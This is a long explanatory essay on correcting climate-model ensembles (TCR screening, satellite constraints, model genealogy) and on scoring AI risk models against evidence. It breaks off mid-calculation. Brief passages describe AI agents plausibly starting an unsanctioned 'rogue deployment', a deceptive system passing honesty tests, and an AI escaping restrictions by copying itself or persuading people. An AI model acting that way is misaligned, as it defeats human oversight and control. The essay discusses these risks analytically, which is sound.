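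The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and several colleagues warned about this in *Climate simulations* (2022), published in *Nature*. They expected such studies to exaggerate extreme heat, the loss of Arctic sea ice, water scarcity and damage to farming. Climate Foresight cites a study in *Science* on the extinction of ocean species, which used averages of the CMIP6 models. Under the study's high-emissions scenario, the world warmed by about 5 °C this century and 18 °C by 2300.

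Comparisons between model generations can also mislead. If a study using CMIP6 finds more severe droughts than an older one using CMIP5, the new models may simulate drought better, or they may just warm more. Researchers who use emulators calibrated to the IPCC's ranges will also project less warming from the same emissions than those who average the raw models.

### Removing the hottest and coolest models

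Hausfather and his co-authors proposed a fix that any researcher could apply. They suggested using only the models with a TCR between 1.4 and 2.2 °C, the IPCC's likely range. The average of these models closely matches assessed warming. Because they are full climate models, they also simulate rainfall, regional temperatures and daily extremes.

The TCR screen removes about 40% of the models. A similar screen based on the likely range for ECS gives much the same global result but removes 60%. Screening by TCR is also closer to what the IPCC did, since models' TCRs correlate strongly with how much warming they simulate to date.

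Boardman and colleagues list the TCRs of 31 CMIP6 models. Applying the screen to this list removes eight models that warm too much and two that warm too little. The average TCR falls from 1.97 to 1.81 °C, almost exactly the IPCC's best estimate of 1.8 °C.

The same list shows how arbitrary a cut-off can be. The Norwegian model NorESM2 comes in two versions with different grid sizes. One has a TCR of 1.48 °C and passes, while the other has a TCR of 1.33 °C and fails. At the hot end, the American model GFDL-CM4 passes with a TCR of 2.12 °C, and the French model CNRM-CM6-1-HR fails with 2.48 °C. Yet between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024, the French model's run warmed by 0.84 °C and the American model's by 1.02 °C. The model with the faster past warming stays in. (These are single runs, so chance fluctuations account for some of the difference.)

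A smooth weighting such as Knutti's would avoid this abrupt cutoff, but it takes more expertise, and researchers would have to choose the diagnostics and σ themselves. Hausfather et al. were trying to help people who would otherwise make no correction, and for them a crude screen that reproduces the IPCC's average is a big improvement.

A more serious problem is that a model's sensitivity may have nothing to do with how well it simulates what a researcher is studying. Projections of drought in the North American Southwest, for instance, vary widely, but the differences are largely unrelated to sensitivity. Screening by sensitivity would discard 40% of the evidence about drought for a fault that barely affects it. Hausfather's group accepts this objection but still thinks the screened models are better than the raw ensemble in most cases.

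### Comparing models at the same level of warming

Hausfather and his co-authors also recommended a method that keeps every model. Researchers look at what each model projects for a given amount of global warming, such as 2 °C, rather than for a given year.

Suppose a hot model warms by 4 °C by 2090 and a cool one by 2 °C, and that in both the heaviest rainfall increases by 7% per degree. In 2090, the increase is 28% in the hot model and 14% in the cool one, but only because the hot model has warmed more. Comparing the models at 2 °C of warming removes this difference, since both then show 14%. It would still reveal a third model whose rainfall responds differently to warming, such as one that shows an increase of 20% at 2 °C.

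Researchers had used global warming levels for nearly a decade before the 2021 report, which featured them extensively. According to Hausfather, 4 °C of warming has very similar effects on most systems no matter when a model reaches it. Scoccimarro uses global warming levels in his work on extreme weather.

The method doesn't show when the world will reach a given amount of warming, and city planners designing flood defences need to know whether 2 °C is likely by 2050 or by 2090. Researchers can take the timing from the assessed projections of warming and combine it with the effects at each level of warming. This usefully separates uncertainty about how fast the world will warm from uncertainty about what the warming will do.

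Comparing models at the same level of warming works less well where speed matters. The deep ocean responds slowly, so it has had less time to warm in a model that reaches 2 °C in 2050 than in one that gets there in 2090. The location of aerosol pollution can also differ between two simulations at the same global temperature. When the path or date of warming matters, Hausfather and Scoccimarro both recommend using a narrower selection of models.

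### Keeping hot models for severe outcomes

Hausfather and his colleagues think researchers should use the screened models to estimate likely outcomes and keep the hot ones for studying outcomes that are unlikely but very damaging. Without simulations of a world with high climate sensitivity, nobody could work out in any detail what it would be like.

The true TCR has up to a one-in-three chance of lying outside the IPCC's likely range. Removing every model outside that range corrects the ensemble's average, but the spread of the remaining models doesn't show how bad warming might get. A researcher who presents that spread as the full uncertainty will be overconfident.

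### A new test from satellites

The evidence on climate sensitivity has changed since 2021. Much of the new work uses the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it radiates to space. Satellites have measured both since 2001, and the imbalance has grown quickly.

Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models*, compared the CMIP6 models with satellite measurements of the energy imbalance for 2001–2023. The trend in the total imbalance was of little use because it had no clear relationship with a model's sensitivity. The trends in its two parts, absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat, were much more informative.

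Suppose that in two models the Earth's energy imbalance grows by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade. In the first, absorbed sunlight grows by 0.5 and radiated heat by 0.1. In the second, they grow by 0.9 and 0.5, a pattern typical of a sensitive model. Faster warming melts more snow and ice, adds water vapour and changes the clouds, which can all increase the sunlight absorbed. The hotter surface also radiates more heat.

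The satellites show a strong increase in both parts. Every model with an ECS of 2.93 °C or below fell outside the range consistent with the measurements. Changes in aerosols could have produced a similar pattern, but Myhre and colleagues calculated that the models would have to underestimate the aerosol trend by at least half for an ECS of 2.5 °C to fit. They also found that low-sensitivity models still fell short of the measured increase when given the observed sea temperatures.

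The test is much less informative about the hot models. Above 4 °C, models with similar sensitivities have widely different trends, so the test can't distinguish an ECS of 4 °C from one of 5 °C. The satellites also show a larger increase in absorbed sunlight per degree of warming than any CMIP6 model. The models may all be missing something, in which case the relationship between their trends and sensitivities could be misleading.

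### Were the temperature records misleading?

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), including Knutti, used the satellite data to estimate TCR in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. They used emergent constraints based on trends in surface temperature and energy imbalance.

Surface temperatures for 1981–2024 gave a transient climate response (TCR) of 1.7 °C, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.2 °C. The energy imbalance for 2001–2024 gave 2.4 °C, with a range of 1.8 to 3.0 °C. Each best estimate lay outside the other's range, and no model matched both trends.

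Part of the explanation may be that the eastern Pacific cooled, whereas models projected that it would warm, as it does during El Niño. The cooling slowed global warming for a time, so a comparison with past temperatures would exaggerate the hot models' errors. The researchers used a statistical model to remove such fluctuations. They concluded that constraints based on data ending in 2014 had been about 0.3 °C too low, partly because of the fluctuations and partly because they left out the warming since then.

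When they used the same period, 2001–2024, for both measurements, the temperature estimate rose to 2.0 °C and the conflict shrank. From the overlap of the ranges, they proposed a TCR of 1.9 to 2.6 °C. The upper end would have been 2.3 °C if they had relied on the longer temperature record.

Boardman and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a peer-reviewed study published three months later. Using 31 models and surface temperatures alone, they found that adding the record years of 2023 and 2024 raised their estimate of TCR only slightly, from 1.76 to 1.81 °C. The new estimate's 90% range was 1.28 to 2.33 °C, close to the IPCC's. Their end-of-century projections were also within 0.2 °C of assessed warming.

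The two studies disagree mainly about how much to trust the temperature record. Boardman's group smoothed the data over 11 years, which removes the effect of a single El Niño but not a Pacific pattern that lasts for decades. Gyuleva's group tried to correct for that pattern, but used a statistical model trained on climate models that may simulate the Pacific badly. Taking the overlap of two partly conflicting ranges is also less rigorous than formally combining the evidence.

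Hausfather's *Comparing climate models with observations* (Skeptical Science, December 2025) found that the average CMIP6 model has warmed about a quarter faster than the Earth since 1970, while the screened models have warmed at about the observed rate. But the Earth has warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the past 15 years, and the full ensemble matches recent trends better than it matches the longer record.

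Fifteen years is a short period for comparing models with observations. From 1998 to 2012 the Earth seemed to warm more slowly than the models projected, but most of that gap later disappeared. It came from natural fluctuations and a change in how people measured sea temperatures. Hausfather notes that the recent period began with a strong La Niña and ended near an El Niño, which exaggerates the trend. He thought a human-caused rate of about 0.27 °C per decade would be closer to the screened models than to the full ensemble. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* describes a 2026 update that again gave 0.27 °C.

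Cleaner air offers another explanation for the recent acceleration. Aerosols reflect sunlight and hide some of the warming from greenhouse gases, and nobody knows exactly how much. Using the 3.9 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide, past warming is roughly:

warming = TCR × (greenhouse heating − aerosol cooling) / 3.9

Suppose greenhouse gases add 3.0 watts per square metre. If aerosols remove 1.0 and TCR is 1.8 °C, the warming is 0.92 °C. If aerosols remove 1.5 and TCR is 2.4 °C, the warming is also 0.92 °C. But if the aerosols disappeared, the world would eventually warm to about 1.4 °C in the first case and about 1.8 °C in the second. We can't tell the two cases apart from the temperature record alone until the air gets cleaner, which has been happening. A June 2026 meeting summary from CMIP mentions experiments that suggest China's pollution cuts played a key role in recent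 warming. If so, the world could warm faster for a while without being more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the IPCC thought.

### Does the 2021 correction still look right?

The IPCC was right not to use the raw average of the models. The average CMIP6 model has warmed too fast since 1970, and the case against an ECS above 5 °C rests partly on evidence from the last ice age, which doesn't depend on recent Pacific temperatures. The satellite studies give no reason to prefer the very hottest models to warm ones.

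It is less clear whether the correction was the right size. Assessed warming was about right if Boardman's estimate holds up, but too low if Gyuleva's does. In that case, screening made the average TCR worse, lowering it from 1.97 °C for all 31 models to 1.81 °C, further from the middle of the new range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C. Screening with that range instead would readmit four of the eight models removed as too hot and reject 12 of the 21 that had passed.

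The low end of the IPCC's range now looks less well supported than it did in 2021, but the central estimate still looks reasonable. Researchers who use the TCR screen should check how their results change when they raise its limits. They shouldn't treat a model with a TCR of 2.3 or 2.4 °C as discredited.

New models will soon provide another test. More than 30 centres are expected to contribute to CMIP7, according to Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*. The first simulations of its seven emissions scenarios, which the next IPCC report will use, ran in spring 2026. In September, Carbon Brief expected initial results later in the year (*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, 2026). CMIP7 will include updated estimates of aerosols, which should help to show whether errors in the earlier estimates have distorted the comparison with satellites. But the test won't be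 decisive, because even if many of the new models are hot, that won't show that the Earth will warm as fast as they project.

The same was true of CMIP6. Giorgi and Mearns's rule, which rewards agreement, might also have given the hot models less weight, but only because they were unusual. The IPCC had better reasons, based on temperature records, process studies and evidence from the last ice age. Researchers who want to correct an ensemble of AI risk models would need evidence that serves the same purpose, and they can't get it by comparing the models' answers with one another.

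## Whether AI risk models can be scored against a record

Climate scientists can weight their models because people have measured temperature, ice and rainfall for decades. To score an AI risk model the same way, researchers would have to observe whether a catastrophe happens. None has happened so far, and after human extinction nobody would be left to compare the models.

Each year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence about which model is right. Suppose one model puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. Ten safe years have a probability of 90.4% under the first model and 99.9% under the second. Someone who started with equal weights should end the decade with 47.5% on the first model and 52.5% on the second. If both models put the risk near zero until someone builds much more capable AI, as Carlsmith's does, the safe years before then hardly change the weights.

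Researchers can instead check whether a model's predictions about AI progress come true, how accurate its author has been on other questions, or whether one step of its argument holds up in an experiment. Each of these tests only part of a risk model.

### Right about timing, wrong about control

Suppose a risk model has two steps. It estimates the chance that someone builds very powerful AI by 2040, then the chance that people lose control of it with catastrophic results, and multiplies the two. Here are two invented models of this kind:

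| | Powerful AI by 2040 | Loss of control, if someone builds it | Catastrophe by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Model B | 20% | 50% | 10% |

With equal weights, the average risk is 5.8%. AI then advances quickly for two years, which was four times as likely under model A as under model B. If we weight each model as a whole, A's weight rises from 50% to 80%, and the average risk falls:

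0.8 × 1.6% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 3.3%

Fast progress has lowered the combined estimate of the risk of catastrophe, even though a catastrophe requires powerful AI in both models. The model that was right about timing also gives a low probability of losing control, and the extra weight it earned for timing applies to that probability too.

We can avoid this by weighting the steps separately. Model A gets 80% of the weight on timing, but both models keep 50% on loss of control, because the evidence hasn't tested that step. The chance of powerful AI rises from 50% to 68%, while the chance of losing control stays at 26%:

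before: 0.50 × 0.26 = 13%

after: 0.68 × 0.26 ≈ 18%

The same evidence now raises the risk. (The starting figure is higher than 5.8% because separate weights allow for the possibility that A is right about timing and B about control.)

If we weight the models separately on timing and control, we assume that someone's accuracy about timing is no evidence of their accuracy about control. We also treat the two steps as unrelated, which can be wrong, since powerful AI that came early would leave less time to make it safe. But this link is a reason to revise each model's estimate for control, and doesn't make one model's estimate more credible than the other's.

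### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* contains many numbers that anyone can check. In early 2026 its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The graders calculated a pace for each quantity, where 1 means that actual progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, if a quantity took six months to reach some level in the scenario and nine months in reality, its pace would be 0.67.

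Overall, AI progressed at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, but results varied a lot between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks AI systems to fix real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

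The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the measures. They averaged over categories such as revenue and computing power. Using the 15 individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The pace for one measure, the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, was 1.04 compared with a typical run of the forecasters' model, but 0.66 compared with a graph in the original scenario that contained an error.

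A prediction can also fail because the forecaster misjudged the starting point. *AI 2027* came out before METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a trial in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project later concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, which made progress look very slow even though AI had become more useful during the year.

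The group graded the scenario again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, with 75% as a working figure. Part of the improvement may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one, from the grading. The biggest error was about public opinion, since surveys suggest the public is less attentive to AI than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, China's government also merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which hadn't happened.

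These grades come from the scenario's publisher, but it released the predictions and outcomes, so others can check them. The grades are good evidence about timing, so forecasts that AI would stall in 2025 should now get less weight on timing than *AI 2027*.

The scenario's good and bad endings follow the same events in 2025 and 2026, so the grades give no evidence about which ending is more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive, so grades for timing can't change the weight of their argument either. One reader commented under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that forecasters can grade predictions about benchmarks and revenue but can't grade a claim that an AI system shares its developers' aims until something goes wrong.

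Another reader quoted a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power. But she assumed that better algorithms would make computing power about 30% more productive each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, productivity grows 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Most of the model's inputs were good, but this error and some smaller ones in the same direction made the forecast badly wrong. Scoring the inputs separately would show which one to replace.

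Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as technically possible. This makes them easier to interpret but harder to score, because if governments slow AI down, nobody will find out when it would otherwise have arrived.

### Do accurate forecasters agree about the risk?

We could score the person who made a model instead of the model's predictions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its 169 participants about both the next few years and 2100, partly to see whether good short-range forecasters hold particular views on long-range risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarises in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

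Both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
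| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

We could use Bayes' rule to turn these numbers into weights. The four outcomes aren't independent, because faster progress in AI generally makes all of them more likely. If we treated them as independent and multiplied each group's probabilities together, the result would favor the specialists by about 65 to 1. If we count them as a single piece of evidence, the advantage is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

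Even that advantage may not come from a better understanding of AI. On climate technology, the specialists were further off than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. The specialists' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide removed from the air was almost twice the superforecasters', and both were far too high. Perhaps specialists expect rapid change in whatever technology they study, which happened to be right for AI.

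Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress, too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents predicted a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by their accuracy would therefore probably make little difference to the pooled risk estimate.

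The lack of correlation doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-term risk. Only 38 questions had answers, and many concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did well on such questions, and individual forecasters failed to beat either. A forecaster can score well by expecting little change, but that habit would fail if AI caused a catastrophe. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

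The results do support averaging. The participants' median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation. But this shows only that averaging works on questions about the next three years.

### How far could better timing bring the two sides together?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a separate project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

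Suppose the sceptics had thought there was a 25% chance of very powerful AI by 2100. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise fourfold, to 0.48%. Timing alone could bring them up to 20% only if they had started with a 0.6% chance of such AI by 2100. If they thought it more likely than that, most of the disagreement must be about what happens after such AI is built.

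The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is a sensible way to look for evidence, because a test can favour one model over another only if the two models give its result different probabilities. But a single result would have to be very surprising to settle the argument. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% means multiplying the odds by about 208, so the evidence would need to be about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

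Suppose both groups agree that a certain warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, both groups' odds of catastrophe triple. The concerned group's probability rises from 20% to 43%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.36%. An outsider who began with equal weights on the two groups would have only slightly more reason to trust the concerned one, because it had given the sign a 42% chance of appearing and the sceptics had given it 30%. The weights would become 58% for the concerned group and 42% for the sceptics.

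Neither group moved much toward the other during the study, though one of the best questions they found could narrow the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the original tournament had also argued for four months without much effect.

### Testing one step at a time

Researchers can test some of the disputed steps directly, although no single experiment covers all of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an investigation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents would run by themselves without people's knowledge.

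This is evidence about control as well as timing. It makes Carlsmith's third premise more plausible, since companies were using systems that might act against their wishes. It supports his fifth premise, that people would be unable to stop such systems from disempowering humanity, much less. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that outside inspectors found the danger while it was still small, as one would expect if society can manage the technology. To score the two views on the next such investigation, someone would have to collect predictions from both sides before it begins.

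Some evaluations are informative mainly when the AI system fails them. Suppose a safe system passes an honesty test 99% of the time, and a deceptive system that recognises the test passes 95% of the time. A pass lowers the odds of deception by only 4%, while a failure multiplies them by five. Benchmarks of ability, which Jackson and colleagues regard as signs that an ability exists, don't measure how often anyone would use the ability or how much harm would follow.

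Incidents show what happens outside the laboratory, but their causes are often unclear. Victims and companies report only some of them, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether an attacker used AI. *AI 2027* predicted that AI systems in late 2025 would no longer behave as shockingly as some had in 2023 and 2024, unless users prompted them to. The graders found one possible exception, when a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", but couldn't decide how much it should count against the prediction because users had partly provoked it.

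Some incidents and security reviews test the defenders more than the AI. In the scenario, the leading company in mid-2026 was well protected against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were not that well protected, because neither was secure against current AI agents. This is evidence about how well companies can contain a system, but again only for systems at today's level.

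Uplift trials are the most controlled of these tests. Researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare their results with those of the other participants. In one common design, novice hackers attempt a set challenge with or without the system. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model's estimate with the trial result before adding that result to the model. They call this comparison partial validation.

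Suppose a ransomware model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing a difficult step from 20% to 50%, and a trial finds that AI raises it only to 30%. If nothing else changes, expected losses become 1.5 times the baseline instead of 2.5 times. The trial can't test the model's assumptions about the number of gangs or the cost of each attack, and it doesn't include defenders who adapt. As criminals adopt AI, the success rate of attacks without it will also become harder to determine, so trials may be the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

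A trial can also test a model's timing. The AI Futures Project estimates how much faster AI makes software engineers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Its founder Daniel Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of five months and expects AI to be able to replace human programmers when the speed-up reaches 20 times. The time until then is:

5 × log₂(19 / (current speed-up − 1)) months

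| Current speed-up | Source | Time until AI replaces programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Upper result of METR's newer trial | 33 months |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 months |

METR thinks its trial underestimated the speed-up, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo suspects Anthropic's staff overestimate it. A better measurement could therefore move this forecast by more than a year, but wouldn't show whether the AI that replaced the programmers was safe.

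### Checking a model without outcomes

Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues report that AI risk modellers have no equivalent record, because the catastrophes haven't occurred and nobody has documented the near misses well. Modellers need outcomes to show that a model is valid, but the models are meant to help people avoid those outcomes. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop found no solution to this dilemma, though they suggested some partial checks.

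In sensitivity analysis, modellers change each input within a plausible range and see how much the answer moves. In Carlsmith's model, raising the last premise from 90% to 100% raises the estimated probability of catastrophe only from 4.9% to 5.4%, while raising the third from 10% to 80% raises it from 1.3% to 10.3%. Researchers should therefore spend their effort on the third premise rather than on small errors in the last one.

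Another check uses Shapley values, which divide a change in a model's output fairly among its inputs. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their chance of success, so that losses rise from 1 to 6. If we change the number of attackers first, it adds 1 and the chance of success adds 4. If we change the chance of success first, it adds 2 and the number of attackers adds 3. Averaging over both orders gives the number of attackers a Shapley value of 2 and the chance of success a value of 3, which sum to the increase of 5. Modellers can repeat this with different experts' estimates. If the chance of success always has the higher value, the model's ranking of its inputs is stable.

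Both checks can reveal a fragile model, but neither can show that a model is accurate. Multiplying every answer from a model by ten would not change the relative importance of its inputs or how stable the model looks.

Jackson and colleagues also want modellers to list their assumptions, with the evidence for each, and review them when something relevant changes. If police reported 1,500 groups renting ransomware, for example, Murray and colleagues would have to replace their figure of 700 and recalculate. This will stop people from relying on an estimate after the evidence behind it has changed, though it won't validate the model.

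### Could theory replace a record?

AI risk researchers would need a record less if they had a reliable theory of how powerful AI behaves. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a formal model would need before it could help assess the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI system pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They took no position on whether it is true.

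The argument for AI catastrophe is that people can't specify exactly what they value, so a powerful system will have a slightly wrong goal. Pursuing that goal to the extreme would disrupt the environment people need to survive, and restrictions would fail because the system could get around them. A model can test this argument only if it can represent each step. For the same reason, a model of a rocket's flight in which the Moon stays still can't test the claim that the rocket will miss because the Moon moves.

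Kovarik and his co-authors arrive at five conditions.

| Condition | A model that fails it |
|---|---|
| The designers tried to make it at least roughly realistic | Chess as a model of medieval war |
| Concepts that matter to people, such as harm, are not basic building blocks | A world where the AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference centre made of fixed objects |
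| Human extinction is a possible outcome | A boat-racing game where the worst outcome is a crash |
| The AI has a way around restrictions | A copy of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |

The last condition requires that the AI be able to work through other agents, copy itself, disable the restrictions, or do something its designers didn't foresee. For example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle could persuade a person to act for it, copy its program to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find a trick nobody had thought of.

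Ideally, experts could also find the AI's best strategy in the model and prove that it is the best. Each of the five conditions makes this harder. The real world meets all five but is far too complicated for such a proof, and the puzzles that mathematicians can solve leave out something essential. Experiments might require building the systems that could be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might not be able to detect the risk, even if it is real.

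Kovarik and his co-authors haven't shown that AI risk must be beyond scientific study. Their conditions concern one argument about unlimited optimisation, not misuse or gradual social breakdown, and they accept that researchers might learn something by studying parts of the problem separately. They also agree that a model too complex to solve could still be useful for experiments. Climate scientists can't solve their models' equations exactly either, so they run simulations and compare the results with measurements.

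The conditions also help researchers judge experiments. If an AI system stays within its restrictions in a test environment that gives it no way around them, researchers shouldn't reduce the weight of a risk model that predicts the system would escape from a more realistic environment.

### Climate projections are unverified too

A defender of AI risk models could object that this standard is unfair. Climate scientists weight their models even though nobody has checked a projection of the climate in 2100, and a good fit to the past doesn't guarantee a good projection.

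The objection is right that scientists can use a model before anyone has verified its final answer, but climate scientists have tested much of what leads to that answer. The basic physics their models share, such as the conservation of energy, holds at any level of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists have also observed smaller versions of what they predict. The Earth has already warmed as carbon dioxide has risen, and evidence from the last ice age shows how it responded to a much larger change. When the CMIP6 models disagreed about climate sensitivity, the IPCC could test their values directly against this evidence.

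For cybercrime, small AI incidents might play the same role as past warming does for climate models. Suppose there are 100 AI-enabled attacks a year that each cost at least $1 million, and attacks ten times as costly are ten times as rare. A $1 trillion attack would then happen about once in 10,000 years. If attacks ten times as costly were only five times as rare, it would happen about once in 160 years. Good records of small attacks could show which pattern holds up to perhaps $1 billion, but not whether it continues to $1 trillion.

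Models of loss of control are harder to score, because the systems in the record differ from those in the forecast. Today's AI agents may break rules and still be easy to stop because they make mistakes that a more capable system wouldn't. A hundred contained incidents might mean that containment works, or that no system has yet been able to defeat it. Climate scientists have some reason, from physics, to extend past behaviour to a warmer world, but AI researchers have no tested law that connects today's systems to more capable ones.

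Parts of a single AI risk model can therefore fall at different points on the spectrum that Cressie and colleagues describe, from weather forecasts with plenty of data to carbon estimates with almost none. Forecasts of AI progress are most like weather forecasts because new results arrive every few months, and researchers can already weight these forecasts by performance. Estimates of losses from cybercrime could be weighted the same way if companies reported attacks more consistently. Nobody has a record that would justify ranking Yudkowsky and Soares above Narayanan and Kapoor, or the other way round, on whether people would keep control of systems far more capable than today's.

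## Correcting for models that copy one another

Climate scientists use independence weighting to give less weight to models that largely duplicate others. They developed it because many of the models in their ensembles are closely related. The method compares models with one another rather than with observations, so AI risk researchers could in principle use it today, even though they have no record of catastrophes against which to score their models.

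### How climate models become relatives

A research group that needs an ocean model to go with its new atmosphere model has little reason to write one when another group already has a good one. Groups share components directly or rebuild them from another group's published results (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2024). The shared part can be a whole ocean model or just the code for chemical reactions in the air. Scientists who change jobs take their methods with them. A centre may also run one model at two resolutions, or with and without a carbon cycle, and submit both versions.

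The American Institute of Physics' *The Discovery of Global Warming* (2010) includes the historian Paul Edwards's family tree of the main atmosphere models up to the 1980s. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, showed that researchers can find many such relationships without knowing who copied what. They used control runs to measure how much the models differed in their patterns of temperature or rainfall across the map and over time. They then used hierarchical clustering, which joins the two most similar models, then keeps joining the next most similar models or groups until all of them are in one tree. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmosphere model.

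In 2013, Knutti and his co-authors examined the next generation of models in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*. The new models matched observations better, and the poorest of the earlier models were gone, but most of the new ones were still strongly tied to their predecessors. Agreement between CMIP3 and CMIP5 is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

In 2023 Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the code ancestry of 167 models from 38 centres. According to the Earth science magazine Eos, 114 of these models took part in CMIP. If two recent models both contain parts of an older one, all three belong to the same family. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium counts 14 families and the American Institute of Physics counts 12. Deciding where one family ends takes judgement. One of the two largest families descends from the American Community Climate Model, and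 the other from the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The two have a common ancestor, but Kuma and his co-authors treated them as separate because they split in the 1980s.

The three largest model families make up about 70% of the CMIP6 ensemble, up from 52% of CMIP5. The researchers tried two ways to correct for this, ancestry weighting and family weighting. Suppose an old model had two successors, B and C, and C later split into D and E. If the ensemble contains B, D and E, ancestry weighting gives B half of the family's weight and D and E a quarter each, while family weighting gives each model a third.

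Both methods lowered the average climate sensitivity of the CMIP6 models by about 0.25 °C but hardly changed the CMIP5 average. Kuma and his co-authors attribute CMIP6's higher average mainly to six models descended from one built at Britain's Hadley Centre, and to a similar number from the Community Climate Model family. Part of the hot-model problem therefore came from counting related models as if they were independent. The high values from the six Hadley models are closer to one piece of evidence than to six, though they could still be correct.

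Related models don't always behave alike. The two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, have sensitivities spread fairly evenly around the ensemble's average, so giving them less weight would hardly change the result. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium explains that each modelling group tunes a borrowed component to work with the rest of its own model, which can change its behaviour substantially.

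### Dividing one vote among the copies

The 2017 scheme by Knutti and colleagues measures duplication by comparing the models' results. For each pair of models it calculates a distance S, in the same way as the distance between a model and the observations. It then divides each model's performance weight by a number that grows with the number of close neighbours:

weight ∝ performance weight / (1 + Σ exp(−S²/σ²))

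The sum covers every other model in the ensemble. The constant σ, which is separate from the one in the performance formula, sets how close two models must be to count as similar. A model with no near neighbours has a sum of almost zero, so its weight barely changes. If a model's only near neighbour is an exact copy, S is 0 and exp(0) is 1, so each of the two gets half its original weight.

Suppose our four models, which project 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 and 4.6 °C, fit the observations equally well and are far apart. Their mean is 3.0 °C. If another centre now submits an exact copy of the hottest model, the plain mean rises:

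(2.0 + 2.4 + 3.0 + 4.6 + 4.6) / 5 = 3.32 °C

With the correction, the two copies count as one model:

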